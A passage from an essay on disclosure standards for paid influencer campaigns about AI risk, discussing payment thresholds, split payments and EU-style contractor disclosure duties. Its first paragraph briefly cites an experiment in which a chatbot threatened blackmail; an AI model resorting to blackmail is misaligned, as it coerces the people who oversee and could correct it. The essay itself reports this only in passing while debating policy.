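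This reply is weakest on the question the video is about. Viewers can check whether a chatbot threatened blackmail in an experiment, but not whether a system that nobody has built will kill them. Those who discount Dana's judgement on that point may be discounting a correct warning. That loss could matter a great deal, and the experiments on brands don't measure how large it would be. Still, a sponsor that uses its own confidence as a reason for secrecy has to allow the same excuse to its opponents, who are often just as confident.

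Small groups may worry about the paperwork. A $200 travel grant shouldn't require a donor audit, and AI funders don't need to go as far as the drug companies' register, which can record a single lunch. A sensible standard could require the spoken sentence for any payment and a public entry only above some total, perhaps the $5,000 threshold that several newsrooms use for donors. ControlAI's 14 collaborations or FLI's 30 projects would fit on one page of a spreadsheet.

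However, thresholds give sponsors a reason to split payments. Steyer's campaign offered $10 a video, and at that rate a group could buy thousands of posts without any creator reaching $5,000. Counting the sponsor's total spending on a campaign would cover these payments, but the sponsor would then need records from every agency it hired. The European Union handles this by requiring each contractor to pass the sponsor's details along until they reach the publisher. A voluntary standard could put the same duty into contracts, but only the sponsor could enforce it, and the sponsor may prefer not to know about breaches.
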